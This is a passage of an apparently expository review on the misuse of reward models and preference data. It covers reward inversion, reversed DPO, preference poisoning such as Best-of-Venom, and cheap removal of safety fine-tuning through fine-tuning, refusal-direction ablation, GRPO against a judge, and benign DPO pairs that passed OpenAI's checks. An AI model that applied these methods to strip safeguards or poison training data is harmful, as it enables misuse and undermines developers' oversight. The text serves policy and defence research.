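They also found that "best" and "worst" are not simple opposites for these models. Some answers, including code fragments, scored badly both as the greatest thing ever and as the worst. The models also distinguished less finely among bad answers than among good ones. They compared the models' rankings with those from a website where over 12,000 people had voted on things and concepts. Agreement was 0.19 on the 100 highest-ranked items and 0.08 on the 100 lowest-ranked, where 1 is perfect agreement and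 0 is none. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

This makes sense because ordinary training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model needs to be most accurate for those and doesn't need to rank the worst answers precisely.

Single-token answers are unusual, though, and the evidence from full, coherent answers points the other way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested a top-ranked 8-billion-parameter reward model, a successor to the 2024 Skywork models, on 799 pairs of answers to requests for advice in eight areas, from medicine to sport. Each pair contained a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one of similar length and tone. The reward model scored the sound answer higher in every pair, by an average of 37 points.

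*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from the same reward model that help show how large that gap is. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.5 and random gibberish averaged −3.4, a difference of only 21 points. If the sound advice scored about as well as GPT-5's answers, the harmful advice would have scored around −20, well below random gibberish. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, and a deliberate search would surely find gibberish that scores lower than the random kind. Still, on a strong recent reward model, fluent harmful advice may be closer to the bottom of the score range than it is in the toy case.

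Even so, the harmful answers in this test were harmful to the person asking. Bad medical advice is a poor answer by any standard, so a reward model can score it low without detecting danger specifically. An attacker usually wants a competent answer for someone who means to hurt others, and a general quality scorer may well rate that highly, as Bai and colleagues' mainly helpfulness-trained reward model did. Training a model to lower such a score would make it less competent at helping with crimes.

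In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in a much smaller reward model, with 435 million parameters. They estimated how much its score changed when a text was harmless instead of harmful, with other features held constant. After training on general data alone, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. After further training on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Inverting the earlier version and training a model on it would, if anything, have made that model slightly more harmless.

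The safety-trained version was also imprecise, scoring the answer that people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs. Some of these mismatches were due to problems with the labels. GPT-4 Turbo, which the team used for a second opinion, agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after safety training.

### How far the score can be trusted under pressure

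Training a language model against a reward model changes which answers the reward model scores. Over-optimisation happens when a language model's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Similarly, when a language model is trained to lower its score, the score can keep falling after the answers stop getting more harmful.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a trick that avoids the cost of human judges. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled the data, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and language models then trained against the smaller ones. The gold score of the result followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain for reinforcement learning is roughly

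$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance it has vanished, and beyond that the trained model is worse than the one it started from. Larger language models gained less from the process but over-optimised by about the same amount.

The KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model, but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty limits how far the model moves and seems to do little to improve what the model learns along the way. An attacker could presumably get much the same effect by stopping training early.

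The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that score and quality diverge especially when the reward model was trained on little preference data.

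Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much difference the data makes. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The improvement over the starting model is then at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In words, either the budget or the data sets the limit, and extra data raises it very slowly. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

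A bell curve is symmetrical, so the same limit should apply to someone who pushes the true reward down. For a dataset the size of Skywork-Reward's, about 82,000 pairs, the limit is 4.9 standard deviations if every answer is relevant. Cutting the dataset to a tenth of that size only lowers the limit to 4.4. Real reward models are less accurate at the bottom of the scale, so an attacker would probably fall well short of either figure. But the small difference between them suggests that a developer worried about inversion gains little by publishing only a sample of the data.

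Without a KL penalty, a search can also find nonsense that gets top scores. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to produce text that means nothing to a human reader but scores as high as possible. The reward model that gave GPT-5's answers +17.5 gave the two versions of their attack averages of +33.6 and +43.8. In the stronger version, all 800 pieces of gibberish scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. This reward model had ranked first on a standard benchmark, so a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a reward model's scores will stay reliable when someone trains against it.

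Developers can partly repair such faults. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find strange answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly, which gives the developer examples to correct. This work targets overrated answers because ordinary training steers models toward them. Few developers have reason to look for answers that score too low, so the errors an attacker would encounter by inverting the reward model are likely to remain.

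### The scoring rule in a pair of models

Withholding a reward model doesn't necessarily keep its scoring rule private, because the versions of a model before and after fine-tuning together define an implicit reward. Safety fine-tuning makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, so the implicit reward it produces works as a rough safety score. The two models don't need to share an origin. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model as a fine-tuned version of any other and calculate the reward that would have produced it.

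The raw score has the same weakness as an ordinary reward model. Its most extreme values go to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because a tiny probability divided by an even tinier one can be a large number. Christian and colleagues got round this by giving more weight to tokens that at least one of the models is likely to use. To check the corrected score, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority and confirmed that the score picked out those words. In all 21 available pairings of Gemma and Llama models, the Gemma-to-Llama score ranked "Freedom" above "Love", which matches a difference in how reward models built on the two families score these words.

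A reward can also be partly recovered from a tuned model's behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reconstructed reward models from language models trained to be less toxic, then used these reward models to train other language models. The experiments covered only toxicity and very small models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, so they don't show that anyone could rebuild the reward model behind a modern chatbot.

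*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the main test of whether someone could misuse an implicit reward, is now more than two years old. It used pairs of pre-trained and safety-tuned models to imitate the result of reward inversion without any training. It tested four model families on three sets of requests, with half the requests innocent and half harmful, and used two automatic detectors to check the answers. The method produced the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of the 48 comparisons.

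The table gives the average rate for each family. The middle column is a comparison method that does without the safety-tuned model.

| Model family | Pre-trained model told to be malicious | Comparison method, pre-trained model only | Emulated Disalignment, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

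Zhou and colleagues say that their method doubles the harmfulness of pre-trained models. On these averages, the increase is between 64% and 110%. But the attacker can use the pre-trained model either way, so what the safety-tuned model adds is better measured against the middle column. It adds between 6 and 10 percentage points. This effect is real and supports West and Aydin's claim that safety training can give an attacker useful information, but most of the harmful output was available without the safety-tuned model.

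A second experiment tested the intuition that safer models are more dangerous to reverse. The team used Anthropic's preference data to train a series of models, each more strongly optimised for safety than the last, and applied the method to each. Up to a point, safer models produced more harmful results, and the method even beat direct training against the reward. At the strongest safety settings, it did far worse than direct training because its answers were too short to do much harm. Applying the method more strongly to a given pair of models also raised the harmful rate at first and then lowered it. Zhou and colleagues compare this to over-optimisation, and the insulting answer in the toy case rises and falls in the same way.

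These figures count answers that a detector flagged as harmful, so an insult can count as much as a workable plan for a crime. The models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, could offer little expertise. The method also needs each model's full output probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so in practice it applies to open-weight models. Nobody appears to have published an independent test on newer ones.

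Withholding the reward model protects less than it seems to when a family's base and safety-tuned versions are both public. Still, reward models generally rank answers more accurately than implicit rewards do. A developer who publishes only the safety-tuned version gives away less, but still gives away something, because the method also worked on pairs of models from different families that shared a vocabulary.

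### Rewards that are safe to negate

If the danger comes from the outcomes a reward scores lowest, a developer could design the reward so that negating it leads to a harmless, pointless outcome instead of a terrible one. This proposal came out of worries that an accident like OpenAI's could happen to a much more powerful system, but it would apply equally to a published reward model.

In the toy case, suppose the developer adds a decoy, such as a blank answer, and trains the reward model to score it at −12. Suppose also that the decoy starts with a probability of 0.1%, taken from the mediocre answer's share. Ordinary training at β = 1 reduces the decoy to about one answer in a billion, too rare to affect normal use. If someone inverts the reward at β = 1, the blank answer takes 99% and the insulting answer's share falls from 34% to 0.2%. Gibberish already provides some unplanned protection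 of this sort in general quality scorers.

The decoy works less well when the KL penalty is strong. At β = 2 the insulting answer still has a 9% share, compared with 14% without the decoy. A careful attacker would choose a strong penalty to keep the model fluent. The decoy also has to be something the model occasionally writes.

A more basic objection is that the decoy leaves the order of all the other answers unchanged. A reward model that ranks sound advice above harmful advice still does so after the developer adds a blank answer at the bottom. An attacker can compare only coherent answers, or skip the reward model and reverse the labels in the preference data. Puri and Prakash's attack retrained the reward model itself on reversed labels, which a decoy would not prevent. The proposal therefore protects against mistakes much better than against deliberate misuse.

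Mistakes have simpler remedies. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a flipped sign, and OpenAI's run lasted as long as it did because nobody was awake to read them. An automatic check that known good answers still score higher than known bad ones would catch most such bugs before training starts.

Making the bottom of the scale uninformative would also make a reward model less useful for safety. Christian, Kirk and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more sensitive to differences among bad answers to steer language models away from harm. A filter that blocks dangerous text depends on the same sensitivity. Increasing that sensitivity would make a reward model better for safety, but also more useful to someone who inverts it.

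Developers can ease this conflict by scoring harm and quality separately, as BeaverTails does with its cost model and its helpfulness reward model. They could then publish the quality scorer, which mostly yields poor answers when negated, and decide separately about the harm scorer. But someone who had both scorers could reward harm and competence together. A single mixed scale makes that harder, because a competent answer to a dangerous request gains points for quality and loses them for harm, so neither raising nor lowering the score reliably favours it.

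## Reversing or reusing preference data

Someone who has preference data can misuse it without a reward model. They can train a model on the data with the labels reversed, or ignore the labels and train it to imitate the harmful answers. Reversing the labels should in theory have the same effect as inverting the reward, but its results in experiments have been erratic, and imitation has worked more reliably.

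### Why swapping the labels reverses the score

The symmetry of the Bradley-Terry formula makes this easy to check. If someone swaps every label in a dataset, the probability that the file marks answer a as better than answer b becomes

$$1 - \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sigma\big(r(b) - r(a)\big) = \sigma\big([-r(a)] - [-r(b)]\big)$$

Swapping the preference labels gives the same formula with −r in place of r. So if r is the best fit to the original labels, −r fits the swapped labels exactly as well. Training a model to raise −r is reward inversion, and DPO on swapped labels has the same ideal solution.

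Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use a notation that makes the symmetry easy to see. They write each label as o, which is +1 if a is better and −1 if b is, so that the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(o \, \beta \, m)$$

where m measures how far training has raised the probability of a relative to b. Reversing a label changes the sign of o and nothing else. At the start of training m is zero for every pair, because the model hasn't moved yet, so the first step on reversed labels is the exact opposite of the first step on the original ones. After that the two runs are working on different models and needn't mirror each other.

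Reversing preference labels keeps all the information only if every label is reversed. If someone swaps a random half of them, each answer is labeled better half the time, so the labels carry no information about which answer was preferred. If a random quarter are swapped, an answer with a three-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons instead of 95%, and a reward model fitted to the labels would give it a lead of only about one point.

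### What a real dataset teaches in reverse

Real preference labels contain a lot of noise. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on reducing human labelling, reports that a model trained on Anthropic's data disagreed with 25% of the labels in that data. Flipping those labels before running DPO gave better results than using the originals. Many of them were therefore probably wrong, and an attacker who reversed the whole dataset would correct them. This noise weakens the training signal about as much for an attacker as for a developer.

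The content of the rejected answers matters more, because reversing the labels pushes a model towards them. In a general dataset, they are mostly just less good. The rejected answer to a cooking question may be vague or leave out a step, so a model trained on the reversed pair learns to write worse recipes. The Skywork safety pairs favour refusals only for harmful prompts, so reversing all of them would teach a model to help with dangerous requests but also to refuse innocent ones. To avoid those refusals, an attacker would have to sort the prompts first.

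Few of the pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data contain what an attacker would want a model to learn. The table extrapolates the shares that Chehbouni and colleagues found in their sample of preferred answers to all 42,000 pairs, and lists what reversing the labels would presumably teach a model in each case.

| Preferred answer | Share | Approximate number of pairs | Likely lesson after reversal |
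|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, or an explanation of the harm | 11.8% | 5,000 | Comply instead of refusing |
| A failure, such as nonsense or a repeated question | 44.5% | 18,700 | Write something harmful instead of nonsense |
| A harmful answer | 43.7% | 18,400 | Choose the worse of two harmful answers |

A modern chatbot hardly ever writes nonsense, so the second group would teach it little. In the third group both answers go along with the request, and training the model away from the milder one could even make it less compliant. That leaves about one pair in eight with a clear contrast between refusing and complying. Judging by the attack experiments below, five thousand such pairs would still be plenty, but the file doesn't mark them.

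It also doesn't mark how serious they are. Anthropic deliberately gave its crowdworkers no definition of harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues found prompts on subjects ranging from what a person would spell in alphabet soup to violent crime.

Even when used as intended, the data has some odd effects. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, on either the helpful part alone or the full dataset. With the full dataset, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from under 2% to between 44% and 63%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. One of the models used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%, often to say that it hadn't understood the question. Reversed training would discourage the same phrases, which might weaken real refusals too, since many of them also begin with an apology.

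### Tests on language models

The main comparison of reversed preference training with simple imitation is *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (Yi, Ye and colleagues, 2024). It tested both methods on two families of safety-trained chat models from 2023, Llama 2 from Meta and Baichuan 2 from the Chinese company Baichuan, each in two sizes. The harmful material was a public red-teaming collection with 50 undesirable requests and 50 answers to each.

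For the imitation test, they trained the models to reproduce these answers. For the preference test, they used DPO, with the harmful answers labelled as better and each model's own refusals as worse. A published preference dataset with its labels swapped would have included dull pairs and pairs in which both answers were harmful. Their data avoided such pairs, which should have made reversal easier.

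The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered in a test set that did not overlap with this training material. GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

| Model | Before the attack | After imitating harmful answers | After reversed preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | 1.9% | 74.4% | 9.4% |
| Baichuan 2 Chat, 7 billion | 3.7% | 71.7% | 80.4% |
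| Baichuan 2 Chat, 13 billion | 4.0% | 75.8% | 58.9% |

Imitation worked on all four models. Reversed preferences worked on both Baichuan models but left the smaller Llama model almost unchanged. The larger Llama model mostly deteriorated. Its score on a test of conversational quality fell from 7.0 to 1.8 out of 10, and on two of the other test sets it answered fewer harmful requests than before the attack.

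In an analysis they call preliminary, Yi and colleagues suggest that the Llama models resisted because the best setting found for those models had a larger β, which ties a model more closely to its starting point. If so, the two Llama results look like the two ways reward inversion can fail, since one model stayed near its starting point and the other lost its fluency.

The figures are rough. On another test set, the judge counted 44% of the *unmodified* smaller Llama model's answers as harmful, so either that set was mild or the judge was too strict. The attacks also didn't require preference data, since some in the same study used no harmful answers.

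Part of the explanation may be that DPO rewards widening the gap in likelihood between the better and worse answers. Training can do this by making the worse answer less likely, not only by making the better one more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the worse answer has a disproportionate effect on training, and that both answers can become less likely at once, which shifts probability to answers that aren't in the data. In reversed safety data, the answer labeled worse is a refusal, so training can make that refusal rare while the model switches to a differently worded one.

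*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) used DPO to train a model to prefer unsafe answers to standard refusals. The model's firm apologies became hesitant, but it didn't switch to unsafe answers. A related method, ORPO, completely overwrote the model's safeguards. ORPO combines a DPO-style comparison of answers with direct imitation of the preferred one, which suggests that imitation was mainly responsible for removing the safeguards. DPO was more effective at restoring safety to a corrupted model.

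Training a model to refuse doesn't always work either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The training metrics looked good, but the model kept complying. The paper's explanation is that a small dataset can't shift a strong existing habit. The same would apply to an attacker facing a model with a strong habit of refusing.

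Puri and Prakash also recently used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful advice was labelled better. The Llama 3.1 model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the sound one in 25% of new pairs before training and in 67% to 71% afterwards. For the Qwen3 model, the share rose only from 23% to about 30%. After DPO, none of 800 answers to broad questions unrelated to the training topic was misaligned, compared with between 1.2% and 8% after imitation training on the harmful answers alone. Training can thus make a model assign a higher probability to harmful text without making it start to write such text.

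These studies used different models and measures, and attackers can tune a method for longer than researchers usually do. But the studies agree that reversed DPO is unreliable and that anyone with full harmful answers has a simpler option.

### Turning a reward model round with 1,000 pairs

In their main experiment, Puri and Prakash took two strong open reward models, which their developer had trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained them further on just 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance. A language model had written both answers in each pair, one sound and one harmful but plausible, and the harmful answer was labelled as better. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising one writer's style.

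The change spread far beyond the training topic. Before training, the Llama-based reward model scored the sound answer higher in every test pair. After medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 87.6% of pairs, and after financial training, in 95.5% or 97.6% (the paper gives both figures). For the Qwen-based model, the figures were 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training. A Llama-based control, trained on pairs of sound medical answers with the politer one labelled better, scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of pairs.

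These figures are far higher than those for the language models trained on the same pairs. The comparison is a little uneven, because the labels directly train a reward model's score, while the probability a language model assigns to a text also depends on its wording. The language models also started with a preference for harmful answers of about 25%.

The reversal happened in two stages. A reward model represents an answer as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes the score from the vector's direction. Early in training, the angle between the directions for sound and harmful answers fell from 27.6° to 3.5°. The same thing happened in the politeness control, so it seems to be a side effect of any narrow training. After that, a rotation of only one or two degrees was enough to make the harmful answers score higher. The average gap between the scores went from 37 points in favour of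 sound advice to about 3 in favour of harmful advice.

An attacker who only wants a score that prefers harmful advice would do better to negate the original score than to retrain the model, since negating requires no training. But a negated score would also rate good work poorly, whereas the retrained reward models still rated it highly. On a standard benchmark, the Llama-based one lost only about 5 of its 84 points and still scored higher than the original Qwen-based one. A language model trained on it would presumably be pushed towards advice that is fluent, well organised and bad for the reader.

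That would be more useful to an attacker than simple inversion, though only for a limited kind of harm. The retrained reward models still chose correctly on 85% to 90% of the benchmark's safety questions. They had learned to prefer advice that is bad for the person asking, but showed no sign of favouring help with crimes. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model using these reward models, and they say that they inferred the danger to developers and did not demonstrate it.

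The experiment is stronger evidence against releasing reward models than against releasing preference data. The attack started from a downloaded reward model, but the 1,000 pairs could have come from any capable chatbot that will write bad advice.

### Taking the harmful answers and ignoring the labels

BeaverTails has become a standard source of attack material for researchers studying how to defend open-weight models. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) used it to attack a model in order to test a defence that scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text, so that later training can't easily restore it.

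They used the dataset's safety labels to select unsafe questions with unsafe answers. Their defence also needed a safe answer to each question, so they had Llama 2 write refusals and used a classifier to check them. This left 18,106 samples. The attack only trained the model to imitate the harmful answers, without comparing better and worse ones, so it used the labels only to find harmful text quickly.

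On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the unmodified Llama 2 model scored about 0.05. An attack with 100 samples left the score between 0.04 and 0.06. With 1,000 samples it rose to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on how aggressive the training was, and with 10,000 it rose to between 0.72 and 0.74. A thousand samples is about 1% of the distinct question-answer pairs in BeaverTails, so publishing only a small part of such a dataset would do little to prevent this use. Even 100 samples can be enough, since a longer attack with that many from a different source raised a defended model's score to 0.74.

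Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a text was harmful, and these classifiers did no better after the attack than before. They conclude that the attack added no new knowledge about harm and instead made the model's existing knowledge usable. The answers in BeaverTails came from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, which is consistent with that conclusion. The dataset can apparently stop a model from refusing, but it adds very little expertise. The invented dataset in Case B could add more, because a capable recent model wrote its harmful answers.

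Representation Noising was only partly successful as a defence. It kept scores to 0.13 or below in the main tests, while further safety training gave no protection, with scores of about 0.75 after the attack. But stronger attack training defeated Representation Noising, and so did harmful samples from a source not used to build the defence. Rosati and colleagues list reversed DPO among the attacks that still needed testing. They used the same BeaverTails data for the attack, the defence and the classifier that measured harm, and would otherwise have had to make their own dataset.

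### What makers of uncensored models use

Researchers' use of BeaverTails as attack material shows that it works, but not that malicious users depend on it. Researchers have a reason to choose a well-known public dataset because it lets them compare their results with other people's. An attacker doesn't need that comparison and can use whatever data is available.

Released preference data has many substitutes. *QA-LIGN* (2025), a project on making models safer, used an "uncensored" model, one whose maker has removed its refusals, to write the harmful half of its preference pairs. For one of their tests, Rosati and colleagues used a model they had already corrupted to write new attack data. Once one uncensored model is available, it can produce the data for corrupting others.

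And many are available. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidate entries. They counted 12,360 connected with the removal of safeguards:

- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers
- 547 merges of several models
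- 178 malicious datasets

Researchers also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Two-thirds of the entries they counted on Hugging Face were compressed copies, which supports the point that one skilled team can supply many users.

Original uncensored models outnumber the 178 malicious datasets by about twenty to one. The models' makers may use the same few popular datasets, keep their data private, or use methods that need no harmful data. The counts don't show which of these explains the gap. Some of the 178 datasets could also be filtered copies of published safety collections.

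An earlier study of how criminals use such models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), collected 17,104 models related to removing safeguards and 1,309 associated datasets. It started from the descriptions that people upload with their models, which may list the training data. Checking these descriptions is a promising way to find out how often safety datasets are used, but a model's maker can leave out the training data, and an associated dataset may be ordinary. Neither total measures how often people reverse or filter published preference data.

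A tally of the datasets listed for uncensored models would be good evidence if it separated safety collections from material written for uncensoring. Without one, it is reasonable to think that some people use published safety data, because it is free and effective. The claim that they could not uncensor models without it has much less support.

### Poisoning, where the developer is the victim

The misuse described above involves someone deliberately training a harmful model. In preference poisoning, an attacker tampers with data that another developer will use. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve swapped labels, but a poisoner has to get the altered data into the developer's training unnoticed. Someone misusing their own copy of a dataset can swap every label without having to hide the change.

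In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how little preference data an attacker would need to add to make a chatbot mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way. They added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from a collection based on Reddit votes. Reward models trained on the altered data strongly preferred answers with the planted message. The team then repeatedly had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest.

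After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning the planted message was becoming more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Positive messages planted using the Anthropic data appeared in at least 95% of answers for every name tested. Negative messages were harder to plant. The models were small and old by current standards, but the attack was hard to spot. The poisoned reward models scored the same as the clean ones on ordinary test pairs, about 72% for the Anthropic data, and the added answers closely resembled the real ones.

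The attack corrupted both the reward model and the examples that the language model first learned from. When the team used a clean reward model to pick among the poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked the planted ones unless they were in the majority. Developers can therefore partly protect themselves by getting the training data for each model from a different source.

Training software can also tamper with preference data, even if the public file is intact. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes hypothetical software that secretly finds pairs about hate speech in a user's own data and swaps their labels. When it swapped all of them, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A user with no clean version for comparison might easily blame the lower accuracy on noisy data. Withholding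 preference datasets would not stop this attack, because the software alters data the user already has.

Yang and colleagues asked how many labels a poisoner must swap. In the simplified type of model they studied, each swap shifts the pull of the training data by a fixed amount, however far training has got. If g is the strength with which the clean data pulls a model away from the attacker's target, the number of swaps is at least

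$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

because one swap can cancel at most 2β of that pull. A target close to what the clean data already teaches is therefore usually cheaper to reach, although it may be out of reach if the available pairs don't pull in the right direction. Finding the best labels to swap is also a hard computational problem in general. Modern language models are more complicated than this, and for them the effect of a swap changes as training goes on.

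Defences against swapped labels are still developing. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers a developer who has no clean data to check against and knows only the maximum number of labels an attacker could have swapped. The approach makes sense only if that number is well below the size of the dataset. If the attacker could have swapped every label, the developer couldn't tell from the labels alone which version was the original, because a fully reversed dataset is as consistent as the true one. In practice, a developer would notice a full reversal by reading a few pairs, so a small number of carefully chosen swaps is the harder problem.

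## Removing safety fine-tuning without any released reward data

Reward inversion and label reversal both work some of the time. But publishing the files they need adds little risk if people can remove a model's safety fine-tuning just as easily without them. The easiest option is to download one of the thousands of uncensored models already online. Removing the fine-tuning from a different model, such as a newer one, takes some work, and experiments since 2023 have measured how much.

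### From ten examples to no training at all

The early experiments trained models to imitate examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) studied Llama 2 Chat, which has public parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. After training on ten harmful examples, both models responded to most harmful prompts. For GPT-3.5, this cost less than $0.20. The models also helped with tasks not in the examples, such as writing malware, so the team concluded that the training had removed a general restraint and taught the models nothing new. Training on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened safety, but less. Henderson, Qi and colleagues summarised the results in a 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*.

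Removing safety training from larger models wasn't much harder. In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported doing it to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests and kept its abilities on two general tests. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that the process took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for a newer model of the same size. It estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

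The closed GPT-3.5 was the cheapest of the 2023 targets, although *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews this work, says that removing safeguards is far cheaper when a model's parameters are public. The more important difference between closed and public models is control. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the data customers upload and withdraw a corrupted model, but nobody can do either for a model on someone else's computer.

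In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no training. Refusal in the chat models they studied depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal state, much like the steering vectors in West and Aydin's first example. When a model processes a request it is going to refuse, its state shifts along this direction. If someone edits the parameters to prevent that shift, the model mostly stops refusing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) included this method in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of tools for testing open-weight models, and found that it preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. Finding the direction requires some harmful and some harmless prompts, but no answers, labels or scores.

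This is good evidence for one part of the alignment paradox, the claim that safety training separates good from bad inside a model. It also weakens the case for withholding reward data, because anyone with the finished model's parameters can find that separation.

### Training against a judge model

The methods above don't use a score, so they provide little evidence about whether a published reward model would help someone who wanted to train against one. Recent reinforcement learning experiments address this question directly because they use the same kind of training that a stolen or inverted reward model would be used for, but a judge model does the scoring.

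*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful prompts without answers. Each model wrote several answers to each prompt, a general 8-billion-parameter chat model rated how fully each answer complied with the harmful request, and training favoured the higher-rated answers. A different judge, which the team had checked against human ratings, gave 96% of the trained models' answers the highest harmfulness score, compared with an average of 85% for models trained to imitate harmful answers to the same prompts. Most of the models largely kept their general abilities. In a test on one model, training with only ten prompts still gave a success rate of 89%.

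The "safety buffer" in models trained on their own answers had suggested that an attacker would gain more from a dataset of harmful answers than from a scorer such as a reward model, but in HarmRLVR the scorer worked better. The buffer apparently doesn't protect against a deliberate attack, at least in models of this size.

The training algorithm helps to explain why. It is a standard one called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same prompt. If answer i has score r_i, its "advantage" is

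$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that four answers score 1, 1, 2 and 5 out of 10. The last has an advantage of about +1.7 even though its score is mediocre. A model therefore doesn't need to produce a fully harmful answer at the start for training to have something to work with. It only needs some answers to be a little worse than others.

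The judge's scores can also be crude, because under this formula, adding ten points to every score or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. The judge mainly has to put the answers to a single prompt in roughly the right order, which is easy when some refuse and others comply.

Using a judge model also avoids a problem with inverting a quality scorer, which can reward gibberish. Users can describe the answers they want in the judge's prompt, so training raises the judge's score instead of lowering a quality score, and gibberish scores badly.

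Microsoft researchers reported a more extreme result in February 2026. They trained 15 open-weight models against a judge model that rewarded direct, detailed and actionable answers. The only prompt they used was a fairly mild request about disinformation that mentioned no violence, crime or explicit content. All 15 models lost much of their safety training, and in the one model for which Microsoft gives a breakdown, the change spread to every category of harm on a standard test. Their paper, *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai et al., 2026), reports that the models, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters, largely kept their usefulness on six other tests. The method also removed more safety training, on average, than the best earlier methods.

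Microsoft adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployments. This is consistent with its results, because most chatbot users never retrain the model.

### Ten harmless preference pairs

An attacker who wants preference data instead of a scorer seems to need very little of it. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used DPO on the four models for which OpenAI offered it to customers in April 2026. They supplied ten pairs, the minimum the service accepts. The pairs contained nothing harmful and looked like data a legitimate customer might upload to stop a model from refusing innocent requests.

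| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 59% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 70% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 55% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6% | 82% | $0.10 |

The rates before training follow from the increases that Yoon and colleagues report. OpenAI's checks caught one of the older methods the researchers tried for comparison, and consistently blocked it on the GPT-4.1 models, but did not stop the ten pairs.

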